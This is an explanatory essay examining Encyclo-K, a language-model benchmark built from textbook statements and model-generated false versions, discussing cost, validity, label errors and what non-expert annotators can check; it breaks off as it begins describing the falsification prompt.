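# Building language-model benchmarks from textbook statements and machine-written false statements

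## What does it mean to build a benchmark from statements rather than questions?

A benchmark is a standard test for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It consists of a set of tasks, a recorded answer for each, and a rule for scoring. Researchers give it to many models and compare the results. Tests of academic knowledge mostly use multiple-choice questions because a program can grade them. The option that the test's makers recorded as right is called the key, and the wrong options are called distractors. With four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level.

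People have usually written benchmark questions one at a time. A recent alternative starts from a smaller unit, the statement, which is a passage of one line to several paragraphs that asserts something about a subject. Researchers collect true statements from textbooks, use a language model to turn each into a false one, and record a label of "true" or "false" for every statement. A program then combines true and false statements into questions. The fullest example is *Encyclo-K* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which draws its statements from 62 textbooks.

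A score is valid when it reflects the ability people take it to reflect. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, points out that a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. Validity can be low even when every answer in the key is correct. For example, if the right option in a chemistry test is always the longest, a model can get full marks without knowing any chemistry.

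### How experts write a test

GPQA, a science benchmark from 2023, shows what the older approach of writing questions involves. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which were meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that a clever outsider with a search engine should still fail. One of its makers described the process in a post hosted by New York University. An expert wrote each question, another expert in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer revised it once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with access to the web.

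By the post's rough estimate, writing a question took 30 minutes, each expert check 15 and each outsider's attempt 20, for a total of two hours per question at almost $100 an hour. The whole project cost about $120,000, or about $270 for each of the 448 questions, not counting the author's own salary. Experts were also hard to recruit, because the people who know a field best mostly have good jobs already and little interest in extra work.

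The checks suggest how hard it is to write a sound question at this level. Checking experts agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the makers found that the checker had described making a mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%. The remaining 26% presumably include both bad questions and good ones that a competent person got wrong. Outsiders scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question on average, according to the summary of GPQA in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The makers then selected a "Diamond" subset of 198 questions on which the experts agreed and most outsiders failed, though the post's author expects that a few errors remain even there.

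GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when GPQA came out. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page and no longer runs the test on new models because scores are clustered so close to the top. The test was therefore useful for about three years after $120,000 was spent on it.

### The case against collecting questions

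Liang and colleagues have three complaints about collecting whole questions: it is costly, the questions may already be in a model's training data (contamination), and most benchmarks take questions that already exist in textbooks or on websites. The last complaint is unfair to GPQA, whose experts wrote new questions, but once new questions are published, they and their answers may also end up in the next model's training data. *FrontierScience* (2026), a more recent expert-written set, released 160 of its more than 700 questions and kept the rest private, partly to check whether the released ones leak into training.

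They also object that a question usually tests a single concept. A model can answer it by recalling one fact, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model can judge several claims about a subject together.

Their proposal is to collect statements and let questions be disposable. Annotators capture passages from textbooks, which gives 21,525 true statements. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one whose developers trained it to write out a long chain of working before it answers), rewrites them into 21,494 false ones. Here is an invented pair of the kind that results:

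> True: The pulmonary artery carries oxygen-poor blood from the heart to the lungs.
>
> False: The pulmonary artery carries oxygen-rich blood from the heart to the lungs.

These two statements are true and false versions of the same claim. The false one is plausible because most arteries do carry oxygen-rich blood. A program might list it as statement i, add true statements about other organs as ii and iii, ask which statements are correct, and offer "i and ii", "i and iii" and "ii and iii" as options. The program can determine the correct option from the statements' true or false labels, so nobody has to write an answer or think up wrong options. Actual Encyclo-K questions have eight to ten statements each, and the standard set has 5,038 questions.

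The saving comes from not needing annotators who know the subject. They check that a statement is in the right format and self-contained, meaning that a reader can understand and judge it without the page it came from. Statements from the book are labeled true, and those a model has altered are labeled false. These labels can be wrong. If the model had instead changed "the heart" to "the right ventricle" in the pair above, the new sentence would still be true but would be labeled false.

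Assembling new questions from a collection of labelled statements protects a benchmark well if old questions leak into training data, but badly if the labelled statements themselves leak. Liang and colleagues say that the possible combinations of statements are too many to memorize, and they are right. Even the 511 philosophy statements, the smallest group in the collection, allow about 6 × 10^18 different choices of nine. But a model does not have to memorize combinations. If it had learned the labels of all 43,019 statements from leaked data, it could answer every question the program assembles from them.

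Models can also keep getting better at a type of question even when new ones are easy to produce. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the familiar benchmark design obsolete: text-only tasks, easy grading, and a level that human experts can reach within hours. It recommends giving up at least one of these features. Encyclo-K keeps the text-only format and the easy grading. It may be harder than GPQA for some models, but nothing in its method prevents it from becoming obsolete too.

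### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers altered true sentences to make test items well before they had models that could do it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset that tests whether a system can check a claim against Wikipedia, used human annotators. They took sentences from the openings of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, wrote short claims from them, and altered the claims in six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, and making the claim more specific or more general. They could not use pronouns, so each claim named its subject. The dataset contains 185,445 claims.

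Altering a true statement does not reliably produce a false one. The annotators' guidelines use the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK" as an example. Negating it gives a claim that Obama had never been there, which has to be false if the original is true. Substituting something similar gives "Barack Obama visited France," which is a different claim but also happens to be true.

Thorne and colleagues did not assume that it would. They ran a separate round of labelling, in which annotators knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, and had to decide whether Wikipedia supported the claim, refuted it, or did not contain enough information. The instructions were strict. A page that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. When the makers checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four with the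 wrong label. Encyclo-K has no such round for its whole collection, and most of its saving on false statements comes from leaving it out. (FEVER had a different weakness, which *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) recounts: negation was so common in the refuted claims that a system could do as well from the claim alone as with the evidence.)

Later work used language models to make the alterations. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, automatically converted a body of text into true sentences and false variants of them. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 write whole questions from Wikipedia articles that the tested models could not see. Encyclo-K is also no longer the only work to use textbook-style statements. *Programming with Data* (2026) includes instructions for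 a model to turn extracted facts into true/false questions, and gives "The diaphragm contracts to decrease thoracic volume" as an example of a false statement.

### Does a test made from a textbook agree with a human one?

The best evidence on this comes from a related method, in which a model writes complete questions from a document. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, start from the fact that a model with a textbook page can write a question whose answer is on the page, while a model without the page has to know the answer. Their program splits a document into sections, and a model lists the topics in each section that would make good exam material. The model then writes one question per topic, with the answer and a justification for it.

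To see whether such tests measure what human-written ones do, Majurski and Matuszek sampled 100 items from each of twelve existing datasets, nearly all of which pair passages with human-written questions. They had several models write new questions from the same passages, then ran a range of models on both versions and compared the scores using two correlations. The accuracy correlation measures how closely scores on the two versions rise and fall together, and the rank correlation measures how similarly the two versions rank the models. For both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

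| Comparison | Accuracy correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Passage datasets, multiple choice | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Passage datasets, open-ended answers | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Part of MMLU-Pro, rebuilt from textbooks | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The figures for the passage datasets pool questions from five generating models, whose individual results varied a lot. On multiple choice, Llama-4-Maverick's questions gave an accuracy correlation of 0.82 and GPT-4.1-mini's only 0.28, because GPT-4.1-mini's questions were so easy that nearly every model got nearly all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that the length of the questions made them easy, since the extra detail can help a model find the answer.

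The human-written questions in this comparison were also partly written by a model. Many of the originals made no sense without their passage ("What day was the game played on?"), so Llama-4-Maverick reworded them, and it also wrote the wrong options for all but one of the datasets. The same model then came out as the best generator of multiple-choice questions, which looks a little suspicious, but Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewording and report minimal differences.

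The comparison in the last row of the table avoids the rewording problem and is closest to Encyclo-K's setting. Majurski and Matuszek picked six subjects, from biology to psychology, from MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark of academic questions. They generated a new test for each from a free OpenStax textbook, without trying to match the topics of the original questions. They call the resulting agreement, a rank correlation of 0.83, surprising. But that figure is easier to reach than it looks, because the 13 models range from one with 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1, and almost any test of knowledge will put the smallest models near the bottom. Li and colleagues put the rank correlation between MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and ARC, an older set of science questions, at 0.94. The result is therefore decent evidence that a test made from a textbook can separate strong models from weak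 ones, but much weaker evidence about two models of similar strength.

Majurski and Matuszek also read 120 of the textbook questions themselves. They judged 111 to be fully correct, an error rate of 7.5%, and found that the text fully supported 104. In one of the failures, the generated answer said that stainless steel's protective layer is chromium oxide, where the book said only that chromium forms "an oxide layer". They marked the answer wrong, although it is chemically correct. A checker therefore has to know whether to judge answers against the book or against the facts.

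Writing and taking the test with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model in the study, cost about $16, compared with $120,000 for GPQA. But the two products are not equivalent, and Majurski and Matuszek say that their method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models. The NYU post argues more generally that methods that skip the slow human process often give up a good deal of validity, even when they make it easier to get experts to agree on the answers.

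The correlations answer part of that objection for questions whose right answers a model found in a passage. They do not apply to Encyclo-K's false statements, because there the model has to write something that is not in the book. The book can confirm the original sentence without showing whether the change made it false.

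## How are true statements taken from textbooks?

Nobody checks Encyclo-K's true statements against a second source, so a statement can be wrongly labeled true if extraction changed its meaning or if the textbook was wrong.

### From a page to a statement

Liang and colleagues chose 62 university and graduate textbooks in 11 disciplines. They call the selection representative but give no criteria for it, and they do not name the books or editions in the paper.

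Annotators went through the books by hand, took a screenshot of each passage worth keeping, and covered anything irrelevant with a mosaic. Using screenshots probably avoids scrambling formulas, which often happens when people copy text from a PDF. Liang and colleagues then gave the screenshots to doubao-1.5-vision-pro, a ByteDance model that accepts images. They told it that each image contains one complete "knowledge point" and asked for the point's name, content and page number, which lets anyone with the right edition find the passage. They also asked it to retain as much information as possible, leave formulas unchanged, answer in the language of the image and "try not to alter the original expression".

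As described, a person decides where a statement begins and ends and the model copies it out, but the worked example in the prompt is not a copy of the source text.

The source is a passage on ordered sets from a mathematics textbook. An order on a set is a relation, written <, with two properties. For any x and y in the set, exactly one of x < y, x = y and y < x holds, and if x < y and y < z, then x < z. The passage then defines an upper bound of a set E, an element that nothing in E exceeds, and the supremum, the least upper bound. Lower bounds and the infimum are defined the same way with the order reversed.

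The sample extraction rewords the first line and drops both the explanation of how to read the symbol < and the sentence defining an ordered set, even though the extraction is titled "Ordered Sets". It also includes several examples that are not in the source passage as shown, such as a set of rational numbers that has upper bounds but no supremum. These presumably come from the next page of the book. A model that follows this sample will condense and omit material, regardless of the instruction about the original expression.

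One of the extra examples shows how a single misread symbol can make a true statement false. It compares the set of all rational numbers less than 0 with the set of all rational numbers less than or equal to 0. Both have the supremum 0, but only the second contains it. In symbols, the sets differ only in using < or ≤. If a vision model misses the bar under the sign, the extracted statement implies that 0 is less than 0, and it enters the collection with the label "true".

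Omitting a condition can cause the same problem. One of the finished statements in the paper, "Inverse Matrix", closely matches a passage in *Linear Algebra*, a chapter from a 2015 draft of a textbook on deep learning. Multiplying a matrix A by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which makes it possible to solve the equation Ax = b for x. In the chapter, the method works "for many values of A" and only if an inverse can be found, which some matrices do not have. The Encyclo-K version omits both qualifications and reads as if the method worked for any A. Readers who do not take the condition as understood will mark the statement false and lose the point.

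### What the collection contains

Liang and colleagues filtered out about 4,000 passages, most of them because they contained images, and kept about 350 true statements per book.

| Discipline | Subfields | True statements | Share in Chinese | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 14 | 5,309 | 31% | 317 |
| Engineering | 23 | 3,744 | 34% | 303 |
| Literature | 8 | 3,529 | 73% | 456 |
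| Medicine | 5 | 3,152 | 14% | 295 |
| History | 2 | 2,948 | 25% | 311 |
| Law | 1 | 810 | 0% | 292 |
| Economics | 2 | 526 | 66% | 318 |
| Agriculture | 1 | 478 | 0% | 233 |
| Education | 2 | 465 | 0% | 258 |
| Management | 2 | 308 | 74% | 499 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 256 | 89% | 464 |
| All | 62 | 21,525 | 35% | 334 |

The last two columns cover true and false statements together. A token is a chunk of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

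The five largest disciplines supply 87% of the true statements. There are as many subfields as books, so each subfield's statements probably come from one book. If so, all 810 true statements about law come from one English-language textbook, and the benchmark covers only the agricultural knowledge that one author chose to include.

Subject and language are also hard to separate. Nearly nine in ten philosophy statements are in Chinese, while law, agriculture and education have none in Chinese, so a model that reads Chinese poorly will look bad at philosophy. Management, philosophy and literature have the longest statements and also the largest shares of Chinese. Part of the difference in length may come from the tokenizer that Liang and colleagues used, which tends to produce more tokens for Chinese than for English with the same content.

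### One label for many claims

The statements average 334 tokens, or about 250 English words, which is a long paragraph. The shortest has 8 tokens. The longest, in medicine, has 5,366, or about 4,000 words if it is in English, which seems too long for one knowledge point in one screenshot.

The sample extraction on ordered sets contains at least fifteen claims by a rough count. A statement like it gets one label, and it is true only if every claim in it is true. Lakehead University's *True/False Tests*, a handout for students, gives the same rule.

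Small error rates add up when a statement contains many claims. Suppose that one in a hundred textbook claims is wrong and that the errors are independent. A statement with twelve claims is then entirely right with probability 0.99^12, or about 89%, so about 11% of the twelve-claim statements labelled true would strictly be false. If only one claim in a thousand is wrong, the figure falls to 1.2%.

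The same arithmetic applies to whoever takes the test. A model that checked each claim separately and judged 97% of claims correctly would accept only 69% of true statements containing twelve claims. Models probably do not work that way. They may read the passage as a whole and look for something odd, and a model that understands one claim about suprema will tend to understand the next. The real penalty for length is therefore likely smaller, but nobody can determine it from the score.

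Long statements also make the answers less informative. If a model rejects the ordered-sets statement, its answer alone does not show which of the fifteen claims it classified as false. With a false statement, a model can classify a true claim as false, fail to detect the one that DeepSeek-R1 altered, and still get credit.

People who write tests for students have long recommended keeping true-false statements simple. In 1991 Frisbie and Becker reviewed 17 textbooks on educational measurement and listed their rules for true-false questions. Jenkins (2025), in *Do True-False Question Variants Create Bias?*, followed those rules in an engineering course, where each question was supposed to address a single meaningful idea and be clearly true or clearly false. Frey, Petersen and colleagues (2005), in *Item-writing Rules*, found similar advice in 20 textbooks and reference works on assessment,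 which said that true-false items should have a simple structure and be entirely true or entirely false. A US Navy training manual, excerpted in *True False Test Item Format*, recommends short items because long ones are harder to judge.

Each of Jenkins' questions tests a single claim. One reads "A simple horizontal curve is a circular arc with a consistent radius", and its false version has "an elliptical arc" instead. If a student gets this wrong, the teacher knows exactly what the student missed. Even with statements this short, the 53 students in the course judged the true versions correctly 82% of the time and the false versions only 59% of the time. Jenkins thinks that students who do not know the answer may be more inclined to choose "true". An altered word is presumably even easier to miss among 250 others.

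Longer passages have some advantages. Many sentences in the ordered-sets passage mean nothing alone. "No β greater than α is a lower bound of E" needs an explanation of what E, α and β are. Splitting the passage into single claims would mean repeating the definitions in every piece, and whoever wrote the pieces could make new mistakes. A long passage also keeps a condition near the claim it belongs to, unless the extraction loses it. These advantages apply mainly to mathematics. A paragraph of history or anatomy usually splits easily into separate facts, as FEVER's short claims show. For those subjects, single claims would have given a more precise test.

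### Copying the book's wording

Guides to test writing also advise against copying sentences from the textbook. Nova Southeastern University's *Item writing guidelines* include the rule "Avoid textbook, verbatim phrasing". Among the 40 rules that Frey and colleagues found, it ranks 24th by the number of their sources that gave it.

The usual reason for paraphrasing a textbook sentence is that a student who has seen it before can mark it true without understanding it, as the University of Bristol's *Suggestions for writing true/false questions* points out. The guidelines reproduced in *Haladyna (2002)* recommend paraphrasing for the same reason. Frey and colleagues group this rule with those against testwiseness, the ability to score well by noticing patterns and accidental clues. For example, a student who recognises the textbook author's tone has a hint that the statement is true.

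Another reason is that textbook sentences often do not work well outside the textbook. The University of Delaware's *Overheads for Unit 5* warns that they tend to be too general or vague for short-answer questions. "Inverse Matrix" has the same problem, because its source is a good explanation only when the next paragraph discusses which matrices have an inverse.

This advice has little experimental evidence behind it. Frey and colleagues found consistent experimental support for only four of their 40 rules, and most of the others rest on expert agreement. The argument from memory is still plausible, and probably stronger for language models than for students, since a model may have been trained on the same textbook.

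Encyclo-K understandably goes against the advice, because copying true statements avoids the need for expert review. A statement that keeps the textbook's wording can rely on the textbook's authority, but an expert has to check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. However, the vision model works from an example that condenses and rewords its source, so some of the statements are probably paraphrases that no expert has checked. Others will be close enough to the original for a model to recognise.

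### Is the book right?

University textbooks are a good source of true statements on most topics. Specialists write them, lecturers teach from them for years, and authors correct mistakes in later editions. But some mistakes survive for decades. Biology textbooks gave the number of human chromosomes as 48 until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956.

In medicine, a correct claim can also become wrong a few years after the book comes out. American guidelines defined high blood pressure as 140/90 or more until 2017, when they lowered the threshold to 130/80. European guidelines kept 140/90. So "Hypertension is a blood pressure of at least 140/90" is out of date in the United States but still standard in Europe. Encyclo-K has 3,152 true statements about medicine, and without knowing the textbooks' editions, a reader cannot tell how old they are.

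Legal statements depend even more on place. In English law, a simple contract is binding only if each side gives something in return, but German law has no such requirement. A textbook on English contract law need not mention England in every paragraph, because its readers know which country's law they are studying. A passage from that book can contain none of the phrases like "our country" that Liang and colleagues' rules exclude and still be true in only one legal system.

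History and philosophy textbooks contain many claims that other specialists dispute. Some historians hold that Germany bore the main responsibility for the First World War, and others disagree, so a textbook that takes a side doesn't settle the question. Philosophy textbooks mostly avoid this problem by reporting who held what. "Kant held that lying is always wrong" is true whether or not lying is always wrong. But if the extraction leaves out "Kant held that", as it left out the condition in "Inverse Matrix", the benchmark presents a disputed moral claim as true. The guidelines in *Haladyna (2002)* advise test writers to avoid questions based on opinion altogether.

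Even mathematics has a mild form of the problem, because textbooks define some terms differently. In the ordered-sets passage, any two different elements of an ordered set must be comparable. Many mathematicians call this a total order and also use "ordered set" for sets in which some pairs can't be compared. A model that has learned the broader usage could reasonably reject the statement.

FEVER avoids this problem because its labels concern only what Wikipedia supports, not whether Wikipedia is right. Encyclo-K's labels also depend on a source, but its questions ask which statements are "correct", "accurate" or "true" without naming a book, year or country. A model that uses the newer blood-pressure threshold would lose a point that a model using the old threshold would get.

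Liang and colleagues do not estimate how often their textbooks are wrong. The error rate is probably low in mathematics and most of the sciences. Textbooks in medicine, law, history and philosophy are more doubtful, and together they supply a third of the true statements. Adding a few words, such as "under English law" or "according to the 2017 American guidelines", would fix many of the doubtful statements, but only someone who knows the subject would notice which ones need them.

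An old way to test a textbook's claims is to ask specialists who had no part in the book. In *Tinkering with a True-False Test*, Miller sent 102 psychology professors 26 statements, 25 of them from a published examination on a widely used textbook, and asked them to mark each one true or false. Liang and colleagues could do the same with a few hundred of their medical and legal statements, without telling the specialists which book the statements came from.

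## What must annotators check, and what can they not check?

Liang and colleagues have their annotators check the form of each true statement but not its truth, and they describe this work as "requiring no expertise". This check is enough only if a passage that looks complete to a lay reader still means what it meant in the book.

### The three requirements

Liang and colleagues drew up three requirements after looking at common errors in the passages they had collected. "Independence and completeness" means that a statement does not refer to other chapters, paragraphs, formulas or chemical equations, and that it describes its subject fully. "Semantic clarity" rules out phrases that lose their meaning away from the page, such as "our country" or "this region". "Information conciseness" rules out leftovers such as the number printed beside a formula. These invented examples show a failure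 and a pass for each:

| Requirement | Fails | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and completeness | Substituting equation (3.12) gives the period from the previous section. | A pendulum of length L that swings through a small angle has a period of about 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. |
| Semantic clarity | Our country adopted its current constitution in 1982. | China adopted its current constitution in 1982. |
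| Conciseness | Force equals mass times acceleration: F = ma (2.4). | Force equals mass times acceleration: F = ma. |

A reader who knows no physics or Chinese history can sort all six. But judging "completeness" takes more knowledge than the table suggests, because a reader has to know what could be missing. The pendulum formula needs the words "through a small angle", since it becomes less accurate as the swing gets wider. A lay reader would find the sentence just as complete without those words.

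The published counts imply that Liang and colleagues started with 25,563 passages. They removed 3,269 that contained images, then 642 with chapter references, formula numbers or chemical equations, and then 127 with ambiguous meanings. Three annotators reviewed all 21,525 remaining statements and found no significant issues. (For the false statements, they reviewed only a sample of 200.)

The image filter is probably reliable because anyone can see whether a passage contains an image, although it somewhat reduces coverage of subjects that depend on diagrams, such as anatomy. The ambiguity filter removed only 0.6% of the passages that reached it. That may be reasonable for long passages that annotators had already chosen as complete units, but it could also mean that the filter caught only obvious cases like "our country".

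At about 250 words per statement, the collection has roughly 5.4 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 360 hours to read it all for the final review. At that speed, a reader would notice a reference such as "see Chapter 4" but would not have time to test whether a theorem still holds as worded. Liang and colleagues do not say whether each of the three annotators read everything, what counted as a significant issue, or how often they agreed.

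### What it takes for a sentence to stand alone

Decontextualization is the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense by itself. *Get the gist?* (2023) traces the term to a 2020 paper by Parikh and colleagues. The definition in *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires that a reader be able to interpret the new sentence without surrounding text, and that the sentence be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in its context.

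One of their examples comes from a Wikipedia page about Croatia at the football World Cup. To make "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" stand alone, an annotator replaces "their" with the team's name and adds "in the FIFA World Cup" after "thus far". The name makes the sentence understandable, and the added phrase limits its claim to the World Cup rather than every competition the team has entered.

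Encyclo-K's requirements mainly concern whether a reader can interpret the statement. An annotator can judge that from the statement alone, but needs the source to judge whether the meaning has changed.

Choi and colleagues gave the whole Wikipedia page for each sentence to annotators, who decided whether the sentence could stand alone after small edits and, if so, made them. In the main set of 11,290 sentences, 31% needed no change, 60% needed editing, and the annotators gave up on 9%. They spent an average of four minutes per sentence. At that rate, annotating Encyclo-K's true statements would take over 1,400 hours, and most of those statements are much longer than a sentence.

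The annotators often disagreed. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 among experts and only 0.30 among crowdworkers, some of whom interpreted "stand alone" loosely. The crowdworkers agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be made to stand alone at all, but this is a weak result because always answering "yes" would have matched their answers 88% of the time. Four of the researchers checked 100 of the crowdworkers' annotations and judged the content of 89 to be right.

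These sentences were also fairly easy. Choi and colleagues found that crowdworkers had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles, which assume more background knowledge, and the Choi dataset covers topics that need little of it. Encyclo-K consists largely of the harder material. Its passages include more of their own context, but it's still surprising that three people read 21,525 of them and found nothing significant. They probably applied a looser standard than Choi and colleagues did.

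Even the stricter definition has a gap for textbooks, because Choi and colleagues assume that the time, place and culture stay the same when a sentence is taken out of its original text. This is why "thus far" could remain in the Croatia example. The assumption is reasonable for a search engine showing a sentence from a current web page, but a benchmark may show a model a sentence from a 15-year-old textbook written for students in another country.

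### How much context is enough?

A cautious annotator could add every detail from the page, but extra details can make a statement harder to support. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, studied this trade-off in automatic fact-checking, where a program splits a text into short claims and looks for evidence for each. They want a claim to have only enough context to identify what it is about. If a program adds a footballer's date of birth and club to her name, a document can support the original claim but not the longer one, because it doesn't mention her birthday.

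Gunjal and Durrett tested both kinds of error. In an experiment with specially written evidence, rewriting added unnecessary details that made a supported claim look unsupported for 1.7% to 9.6% of claims, depending on the method. In another, with biographies of people who share a name, a checker reached the right verdict using the right person's page for 68.7% of bare claims and 73% to 76% of claims with added context. They also judged 25 rewritten claims from each method by hand. Their own method did best, but it added the right amount of context to only 13 of its 25 claims.

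One of their examples is "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs "In the US" in front of it. The original sentence has no dangling reference or vague phrase, and an American annotator could easily think it complete. A ban on "our country" does not catch this omission, or the same one in a passage on English contract law, because neither text mentions a country.

Annotators may need to know the subject to spot an ambiguity. "George Town" looks specific to someone who does not know that the Cayman Islands and Malaysia each have one. Gunjal and Durrett's method also depends on this kind of knowledge, because it first prompts a language model to identify whether several people or places share a name.

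Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that judging whether a claim has "sufficient" context is too subjective. They propose instead that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true.

An annotator who judges claims only by their wording can accept one that lacks necessary context and reject one that is clear enough. Suppose John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark it false. The missing context becomes apparent only after someone looks up the facts. By contrast, a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the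 Florida recount looks incomplete, but the omission is harmless because only one court fits.

To apply the test, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model rewrite each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence for the two versions separately and compared the verdicts. The claims came from Microsoft Copilot answers and were extracted by four methods that tried to make each claim self-contained. Depending on the method and the search engine, 11.5% to 13.5% of claims failed the test because the two verdicts differed. Some of those differences may have come from the searches finding different pages, and the rate for textbook passages could be higher or lower.

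### A clear sentence that has lost its condition

Here is an invented example of how this can happen with a textbook. A chapter on economics opens by saying that it will consider a closed economy, meaning a country that does not trade with the rest of the world. Ten pages later comes this passage:

> A country's total saving equals its total investment. Its output consists of consumption, investment and government spending, so whatever households and the government do not use up goes into investment.

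In the chapter, it is correct that saving equals investment. If Y is output, C consumption, I investment and G government spending, then Y = C + I + G. Saving (S) is the output left after consumption and government spending, so S = Y − C − G = I.

But most countries trade, so their output also includes net exports (NX), which are exports minus imports. The equation becomes Y = C + I + G + NX, and saving equals I + NX. A country with an output of 100, consumption of 55, government spending of 20, investment of 20 and net exports of 5 saves 25 but invests only 20, and the other 5 goes abroad. The passage is therefore false as a general claim about countries.

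An annotator who checks the statement against Encyclo-K's requirements will probably approve it. It refers to no other chapter or formula, uses "a country" rather than the vague "our country", and has no stray numbers to remove. It also includes an explanation, which makes it look more complete. But an economist would notice almost at once that it leaves out exports.

The passage would then enter the collection labeled "true", and a model could lose the point for correctly rejecting its claim about how trade affects saving.

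The "Inverse Matrix" statement in Encyclo-K has the same kind of fault, since it leaves out the condition that the matrix must have an inverse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Determinant and the Inverse of a Matrix* defines the inverse only for square matrices and explains that none exists when the determinant, a number calculated from the entries, is 0. The course notes *The Inverse of a Matrix* give the example of a matrix whose rows are both (2, 4), so its determinant is 2 × 4 − 4 × 2 = 0.

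Multiplying this matrix by the unknowns x and y gives 2x + 4y in both rows. If the right-hand side is (6, 8), 2x + 4y would have to equal both 6 and 8, so there is no solution. If it is (6, 6), there are infinitely many solutions. The steps in the Encyclo-K statement cannot be carried out in either case. A mathematician might accept the omission, because mentioning "the inverse of matrix A" can suggest that A has one, but a lay annotator is not equipped to judge how mathematicians would read the statement.

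Even teachers of the subject can disagree about how to word a definition. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's student page *guide matrix inverse* says the definition in the course's reference book is "strictly speaking" wrong, because it requires the matrix and its inverse to give the identity matrix when multiplied in both orders. The MIT page uses that definition. The disagreement is probably about what to assume and what to prove, since for square matrices either equation implies the other. An annotator without mathematical training could not tell whether the disagreement affects the label.

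### What experts found in another textbook benchmark

Other benchmarks also require self-contained items. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned multiple-choice options into true and false statements and filtered out those that were not self-contained. Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) set a stricter requirement for *TPS-CalcBench*, a set of calculation problems about protecting hypersonic vehicles from heat. They took the problems from a graduate textbook and required each to be solvable from its stated values alone, without a figure, a table or anything in the worked solution.

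Programs first extracted 4,560 candidates and removed duplicates, fragments of figures and passages that were not problems. They also checked whether the stated values had the right physical dimensions to produce the answer. For instance, a problem that asks for a speed but gives only masses must be missing information. After these checks, 1,930 candidates remained.

Specialists then reviewed the candidates for hidden dependence on context, missing values, unclear targets and wrong solutions. They rejected 770, or 40%. A later check found a group of the remaining problems that still had incomplete values, which an expert needed to reconstruct. The final set has 420 problems.

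This doesn't mean that 40% of Encyclo-K's true statements are faulty, because people chose Encyclo-K's passages by hand, whereas Zheng and colleagues started with a deliberately loose automatic search and estimated that only about a quarter of what it found was usable. Their 770 rejections also include problems with wrong solutions, and they don't report a separate count for missing context. But their result is good evidence that removing visible defects from textbook material can leave many that only a specialist will find.

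Missing information should also be easier to find in a calculation than in a statement. Someone trying to solve a problem that needs the air density but doesn't give it will get stuck and notice the omission. Someone reading that saving equals investment won't get stuck, because the sentence makes grammatical sense even with its assumptions missing.

### Is expertise really unnecessary?

Lay annotators can reliably find references to other pages, undefined "this" and "our", leftover formula numbers and sentences that break off. If they saw the original screenshot beside the statement, they could also find copying errors, such as a "<" that should be "≤", without understanding the formula. Liang and colleagues do not mention such a comparison, although they recorded page numbers that would make it possible.

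Missing assumptions are much harder for annotators to check. If the chapter contains a sentence like "Throughout this chapter, we consider a closed economy", a careful lay reader with the whole chapter could find it and copy it into the statement. But for each passage, that reader would have to search the chapter and decide which of its assumptions apply. Some assumptions appear only once, in the book's preface, or are never stated because the book's readers already know them.

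Whether a statement is true can also depend on its book's conventions. "The log of 100 is 2" is correct in an engineering book that uses "log" for logarithms to base 10. Many mathematics books use it for the natural logarithm, which makes the answer about 4.6. An annotator can't tell from the sentence alone that "log" has two common meanings.

The scope of a claim may depend on the title of its chapter. "Amoxicillin is the first-choice treatment for pneumonia" may be sound advice in a chapter about children well enough to be treated at home, but it is bad advice for an adult in intensive care. Because the statement names a specific drug and disease, a lay annotator has no reason to ask which patients the author had in mind.

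Liang and colleagues are mostly right that their annotators' work needed no expertise, except for checking that statements were complete. Their claim that format validation is all they need "to obtain correct expert-level statements" is less well supported. Their evidence is a review that required no subject knowledge, and such a review would find no significant issues even if many statements had lost necessary conditions.

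They are probably rare in narrative history, where a sentence usually contains its own names and dates, and more common in mathematics, economics, law and medicine, where authors state conditions once and then rely on them for pages. To find out how common they are, experts would need to check a sample from each subject against the textbooks.

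## How does a reasoning model turn a true statement into a false one?

Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 one true statement at a time, along with the title of the textbook but not the page, and asked for a false version that would look right to a good student. Their instructions give much more detail on how to make the statement look right than on how to make it false.

### The prompt

Liang and colleagues assign the model a role, that of a senior professor who lectures on the textbook and writes difficult questions for outstanding students. They then set out three steps:

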